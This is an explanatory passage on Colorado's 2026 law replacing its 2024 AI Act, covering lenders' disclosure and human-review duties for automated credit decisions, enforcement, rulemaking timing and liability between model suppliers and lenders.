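Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than the European one in one respect, by imposing a duty to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026).

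The remaining requirements mostly concern information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a lender to tell applicants that it uses an automated system if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not the score itself. A refusal notice under ECOA is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires.

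She can also ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. The law does not set a standard for when the reviewer should change the decision.

California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A lender whose staff genuinely review every score could therefore be subject to Colorado's rules but not California's.

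The hypothetical lender could comply with all of Colorado's new duties while approving 60% of men and 45% of women every year. It would have to send proper notices and keep its records for three years, but not calculate those approval rates. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

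The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, but they were still an interim draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

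The law helps applicants whose lender bought its model from another company. It confirms that both the supplier and the lender can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it divides responsibility according to fault. The supplier is liable only if the lender used the system as intended and the output materially influenced the decision. A scoring company that a court found 40% at fault could not rely on a contract that made the lender pay the company's share, because the law makes such clauses void. The applicant would still have to prove discrimination, and complying with the new duties would not give either company a defence.
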